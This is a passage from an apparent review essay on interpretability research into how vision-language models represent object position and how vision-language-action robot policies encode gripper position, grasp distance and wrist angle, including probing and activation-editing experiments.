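In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked models for the coordinates of a box around an object and found that the object's own tokens are essential. This seems to contradict Cui and colleagues directly. The table gives the boxes' accuracy after different edits to the visual tokens.

| Edit | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | InternVL3.5 8B |
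|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Replace the object's tokens with an average token | 5.9% | 7.4% | 11.3% |
| Do the same to a random 16 percent of tokens | 33.7% | 43.8% | 70.5% |
| Shuffle the tokens within the object | 35.3% | 45.2% | 37.7% |
| Shuffle all tokens | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Replacing the object's tokens removes its identity as well as its position. After the same edit, the smaller LLaVA model's accuracy at naming the objects fell from 58 to 19 percent, and a model can't draw a box around an object it no longer detects. Cui's exchange of tokens does separate position from identity, because it left the colours unchanged.

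In a second, more relevant experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied random tokens from inside an object into the slots around it, and the predicted box grew to match. Any position the encoder had stored in the copied tokens was the old one, so the models must have relied on where the tokens now stood in the sequence. The team describes an object's tokens as a container whose internal order hardly matters. This description fits the LLaVA models, but shuffling the tokens within the object reduced InternVL's accuracy by nearly half.

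Schaumlöffel and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify each visual token's position in the image. Accuracy was high early in the image encoder and low by its end. It rose again inside the language model, peaking at layer 12 or 13 in the LLaVA models and layer 7 in InternVL. They conclude that the language model reconstructs position instead of relying on the encoder, which is the opposite of what Cui and colleagues found.

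Part of the disagreement may come from the precision each task needs. Cui's probes only had to distinguish left, middle and right, while the classifiers for LLaVA-1.5 had to identify one of 24 rows or columns. An encoder could lose an object's exact column but keep the rough order of the objects. A box needs exact edges, which the language model can get by counting slots. The two teams also used different models with different image encoders, so both tasks would have to be run on one model to show how much the task matters.

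The route that visual information takes to the answer can also depend on whether the picture is synthetic or natural. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the activations of all visual tokens, all question tokens or only the final token. Answers about spatial relations depended on the question's tokens in 98 percent of cases for synthetic pictures and 91 percent for natural ones. When the task was to locate an object, information passed directly from the visual tokens to the final token in synthetic pictures, but went through the question's tokens in about 90 percent of cases for natural ones. Cui's colour questions and Song's patching experiments used mainly synthetic scenes, so their findings about the route may apply less well to photographs.

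*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) intervenes earlier still, changing the position code inside the image encoders of Qwen and InternVL models without changing the picture's content. The paper suggests that this code determines the direction that the visual tokens carry, and that the language model's middle layers pass that direction on to the answer. The experiments did not test this whole chain, though Song's copying of visual tokens covers the later part. Mirroring the position code in Qwen2.5-VL also made the model worse at counting objects, so the edit affected more than left and right.

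## Position and wrist angle inside robot policies

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "Pick up the mug" into commands for a robot's joints. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that linear probes can read the robot's state and actions from such models. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026) also examines the shape these values trace and the effects of editing them.

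Most of its experiments use MolmoBot, a policy for a seven-jointed arm with a gripper. According to *MolmoB0T* (2026), MolmoBot learned entirely from simulated demonstrations, yet succeeded in 79.2 percent of real-world pick-and-place trials. The policy has two parts with 36 layers each. A vision-language model receives the instruction and the images from two cameras, one with a view of the workspace and one on the wrist. An action expert receives the arm's joint angles and plans the next 16 steps of movement by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. The robot carries out eight of these steps before the policy plans again.

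Each layer of the action expert can read from the vision-language layer at the same depth, but no information flows the other way. The vision-language model therefore has to infer the gripper's position from the images.

### Readable values on a curved path

The study treats whether a variable is readable and what shape its values trace as separate questions. Its example is the code $(t, \cos t, \sin t)$ for a number $t$. A linear probe would recover $t$ perfectly from the first coordinate, but the activation follows a helix as $t$ grows.

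The path matters when editing activations because an edit can produce the intended probe output without producing the true activation. Adding $\pi$ to the first coordinate changes the probe's output to $t+\pi$, but the true activation for that value is 2 units away, on the opposite side of the helix.

### Position in three dimensions

The researchers varied the positions of the gripper and the target object independently by teleporting the simulated arm to ten poses and the target to five places in each of 945 scenes. They fitted linear probes for the three coordinates of each position and tested them on houses not used in the fitting. In the vision-language model, R² was 0.92 for the gripper and 0.75 for the target.

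Part of the target's R² comes from table height, which differs between scenes but not within one, so a probe can predict it from the scene alone. When the researchers removed each scene's average, the target's R² fell to 0.57, while the gripper's stayed at 0.92.

The probe for the target reads the instruction tokens. Within a scene, the target's position becomes decodable from these tokens between layers 12 and 21, while the image patches carry little information about it at any layer. This resembles the spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues found in the tokens for object names. A probe fitted on all visible objects did not follow the target as it moved, so the model seems to store the position of the object it has to pick up rather than the positions of all the objects on the table.

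For both positions, accuracy rose until the readout used three dimensions and then stopped rising. A linear probe with three outputs uses at most three directions, so the plateau was guaranteed, and the result shows only that fewer than three dimensions were not enough. The activations may also change with position in other dimensions, as they do on the helix.

The researchers tested whether the three dimensions preserve distances. They took pairs of states from one scene, where only the gripper or only the target had moved between the two states. They then fitted a map from that movement to the change in the activation. A rotation with one overall scale predicted the changes well on other scenes, so a 10-centimetre movement changes this part of the activation by about the same amount in any direction.

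Straight paths through the workspace also stayed nearly straight, but any accurate probe would give this result, because the activation's coordinates in these three dimensions are a linear function of the probe's predictions. An accurate probe does not guarantee equal scale in every direction. The gripper's position can be read from the action expert with an R² of 0.998, but the action expert's version of the workspace is stretched. A rotation with uniform scaling has a relative error of 0.29, compared with 0.04 for a general linear map.

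### Coarse and fine codes for distance

The policy needs a more precise estimate of the distance between gripper and target during the grasp than during the approach. An error of 3 centimetres is harmless during the approach but can ruin the grasp. The researchers suspected that the model encodes distance separately for the approach and the grasp, so they fitted one probe on near states (below 15 centimetres) and another on far states (15 to 70 centimetres).

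They erased 32 far-probe directions from the activations, using the same kind of repeated removal that Joseph and colleagues used for motion direction. R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to nearly zero, but R² for near distances was still 0.71. Removing the near directions had the opposite effect.

They also fitted a coarse probe that treats every distance below 15 centimetres as 15, and a fine probe that treats every distance above 15 centimetres as 15. The weights of the two probes were nearly perpendicular. Fitting them to different targets might have caused this, so the researchers ran the same procedure on noisy artificial activations that encode distance along one direction, and the resulting probes were nearly parallel.

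| Variable and probes | Cosine between near and far probes | Cosine between two fits of the same probe |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, coarse and fine probes | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Distance, separate probes for each range | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Direction to the target, separate probes for each range | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Artificial single-direction code, coarse and fine probes | 0.95 | – |
| Artificial single-direction code, separate probes for each range | 0.92 | – |

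The last column shows how noisy the probes' weights are. Two fits of the same probe on different houses have a cosine of only about 0.2, so 0.04 should be compared with 0.2, not 1. The cosine is also low for the direction to the target, even though one probe decodes that direction about as well as two separate probes. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence for two codes, and the removal test is more convincing.

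Other checks ruled out simpler explanations for the fine code. The gripper's position doesn't predict the distance at all among near states. The fine probe also does more than detect touch, since its error stays at about 1.5 centimetres when the object touches only the surface it stands on.

The artificial activations rule out a straight line, but not a single bending curve. On a quarter circle, the activation moves in one direction at the start and in a perpendicular direction at the end, so probes fitted near the two ends would also point in different directions. The cosine for distance stayed below its ceiling at every cutoff up to about 30 centimetres, as expected if the curve bends gradually. Fitting probes on four or five narrow ranges would help distinguish a bending curve from two codes. The probe directions should fall into two groups if there are two codes, and keep changing from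 range to range if there is one bending curve.

The study suggests that limited numerical precision causes the split, because one direction may be unable to represent both metres and centimetres accurately. That is plausible, but the split doesn't prove it. A policy might also develop a separate fine code because grasping and approaching depend on different visual cues.

### The wrist's open arc

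The joint that rolls the wrist turns from −172.8° to +172.8°, which is 96 percent of a full turn. The wrist's orientations at these limits differ by only 14°, so a circular code, which needs two dimensions, would place them almost side by side. The researchers set the joint to 39 angles across this range, held the other joints fixed, and recorded the activations at layer 9 of the action expert. The activations traced an open arc whose ends lay far apart.

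The study attributes the arc to the joint's limits, but the format of the input could also explain it. The action expert receives the angle as a plain number, and −172.8 and +172.8 are at opposite ends of the scale. A network would have to learn to represent them as close together, which would help little with planning movements, because the arm cannot cross the 14° gap between them and must turn 346° to get from one limit to the other.

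To show the role of the joint reading, the researchers overrode the limit in simulation and drove the joint through several full turns. After each turn, the images were identical to the starting images, but the reading had changed by 360°. The vision-language model's activation returned exactly to its starting point, but the action expert's did not.

The exact return would occur whatever the shape of the vision-language model's code, because the model receives only images and text, and identical inputs produce identical activations. In a separate, more informative sweep of 332°, the model's activations at the two ends lay close together, but the path between them was not a clean circle. Wrist orientation was also hard to decode from the vision-language model's activations, with an R² of at most 0.31, compared with 0.87 in the action expert.

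In another sweep, the whole arm moved so that the tilted gripper orbited a vertical line. A complete orbit would have restored the original orientation, but the joint limits stopped the arm after 228°. The action expert's activations again traced an open arc. We can infer little about the code from this, because 228° of a perfect circle is also an open arc.

The 0.87 figure is for the hand's full 3D orientation, which the researchers described with the same six numbers that Zhou and colleagues used. A three-dimensional readout recovered nearly all of the readable variance. A faithful code for every rotation needs at least five dimensions, but the arm reaches only some orientations during its tasks, and a linear readout may not capture everything the activations encode.

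### Writing a false angle

The direction in which an arc advances changes from place to place, so adding one fixed vector can't turn the encoded angle correctly everywhere. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder that represents rotation about the vertical axis as a point on an exact circle. They then edited the action expert in three steps:

1. They encoded the current activation and moved its point on the circle by the chosen angle.
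2. They decoded the moved point and the original point, and subtracted the second result from the first.
3. They added the difference to the activation at layer 9, at the last step of noise removal.

Editing the code turned the wrist in the opposite direction to the edit, whereas writing +40° should turn it towards +40° if the code were a command. A single edit during a movement changed the planned rotation by −0.33° for each degree written, so a +40° edit changed it by about −13°. When the researchers repeated the edit every time the policy planned, for 32 steps in all, the wrist turned by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edit, again in the opposite direction.

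The study describes this as an edit to a belief, by which it means the network's internal estimate of the robot's current state. Suppose the policy has a goal angle $g$, estimates the wrist's angle as $\theta$, and plans to close a fraction $k$ of the gap. The planned rotation is $k(g-\theta)$. If an edit adds $\varepsilon$ to the estimate, the plan becomes

$$k(g-\theta-\varepsilon)=k(g-\theta)-k\varepsilon ,$$

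so the rotation changes by $-k\varepsilon$. The single edits give $k\approx0.33$. A wrist that is already at its goal will turn away from it, because the policy corrects an error that exists only in the edited activation.

This explanation fits the direction of the response better than its size. With the edit held in place, the wrist should turn until its real angle is wrong by the full amount of the edit, and then stop. The 32 steps contain four rounds of planning. If each round closed a third of the remaining gap, the wrist would turn by $1-0.67^4$, or 0.80, times the edit, which is less than the measured 1.0 to 1.3 times. If each round added a constant 0.33 times the edit, the total would be 1.3 times. The response may vary over the course of a movement, so the mismatch doesn't refute the explanation. If the explanation is right, the rotation in a longer run should level off at about the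 size of the edit.

The opposite response also depends on the policy having a goal. The Mountain Car model, which Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* also describes, has no goal and so no error to correct, and its predicted car followed the edit.

The edits are good evidence that the policy uses the encoded angle, but weaker evidence that it depends on the curve. Even on a full circle, a straight step along the tangent for a 20° turn would miss the curve by 6 percent of the radius, and a 40° step would miss it by 22 percent.

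Steering in a straight line may therefore work well over a limited range. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that linear probing gives rise to linear steering, with probes that depend on the planned action. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that steering along probe directions changes a model's outputs smoothly. Both results are compatible with a curved code if the edits are small or the steering direction changes with the robot's state.

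### Edits to a command

For the gripper, the researchers used gradients to find vectors that, when added at layer 32 of the action expert, reversed the command to open or close while keeping the arm still. The reversals are unsurprising, since the search was designed to produce them. The vectors also pointed from the natural activations for one gripper state towards those for the other, although the search had no information about where either group lies. A single direction captured about 70 percent of the vectors' variance, but edits along it alone also disturbed the arm.

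The same search at layer 9, where the researchers had edited the wrist, also reversed the gripper's command, but the vectors found there did not point from one group of activations towards the other. So the contrast between belief and command may depend on the layer and the method as well as the variable. Searching for edits that change the wrist's planned rotation would show whether late layers also contain a wrist command. They presumably do, since the policy outputs one.

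In the vision-language model, the gripper's command is still readable in layers where editing it has little effect. A linear probe predicts the command from layer 20 with an R² of 0.86, and the command remains readable in deeper layers. But by layer 28, edits reverse the command no more often than a control edit does.

Changes in position between images also affect the gripper. MolmoBot normally receives the current frame and one from eight steps earlier. When the researchers replaced the earlier frame with a copy of the current one, the arm appeared to have stopped. This raised the share of steps with a command to close the gripper by 43 percentage points during reaching and lowered it by 68 points during placing. The researchers suggest that the arm usually stops in demonstrations when the gripper opens or closes, so the policy treats a still arm as a sign that the next stage has begun.

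### Recordings from real robots

The researchers repeated some of the measurements on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms, using MolmoBot and two other policies, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The gripper's position could be read from all three, with R² values from 0.78 to 0.92. However, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 receive the robot's joint state as tokens in the language model's input (*π0.5*, 2025; Fang, Duan and colleagues, *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, 2026). For MolmoBot, the researchers used the action expert, which also receives the joint angles. Because those angles determine where the gripper is, these results do not replicate the finding that position can be read from images alone.

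The coarse and fine codes for distance also reappeared. The recordings don't include the target's position, so the researchers measured the distance to the place where the gripper later closed. The two codes separated more clearly in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 than in MolmoBot, which had never trained on real robot data.

The results for the wrist were weaker, with R² between 0.52 and 0.69 and less agreement among the three models than for any other variable. The researchers acknowledge that some of this agreement comes from their method, because they fitted each model's coordinates to the same labels before comparing them.

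In one recording, an operator turned the wrist between −79° and +84°. Both new policies' representations of the angle formed an open arc, although in π0.5's action expert the arc appeared only when the researchers used the same random noise for every frame and stopped partway through noise removal. The sweep covers less than half a turn, so it can't show whether the arc would close over the joint's full range.

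A sweep of the full range would be especially useful in MolmoAct2. Fang and colleagues convert each joint reading into one of 256 tokens, and the model learns a separate vector for each. This format does not force the representations of the joint's two limits apart, so an open arc there would be better evidence that the arm's physical limits shape the code. The reversed response to edits also needs a test in a second policy, because the researchers were working from recordings and could not intervene during a movement.
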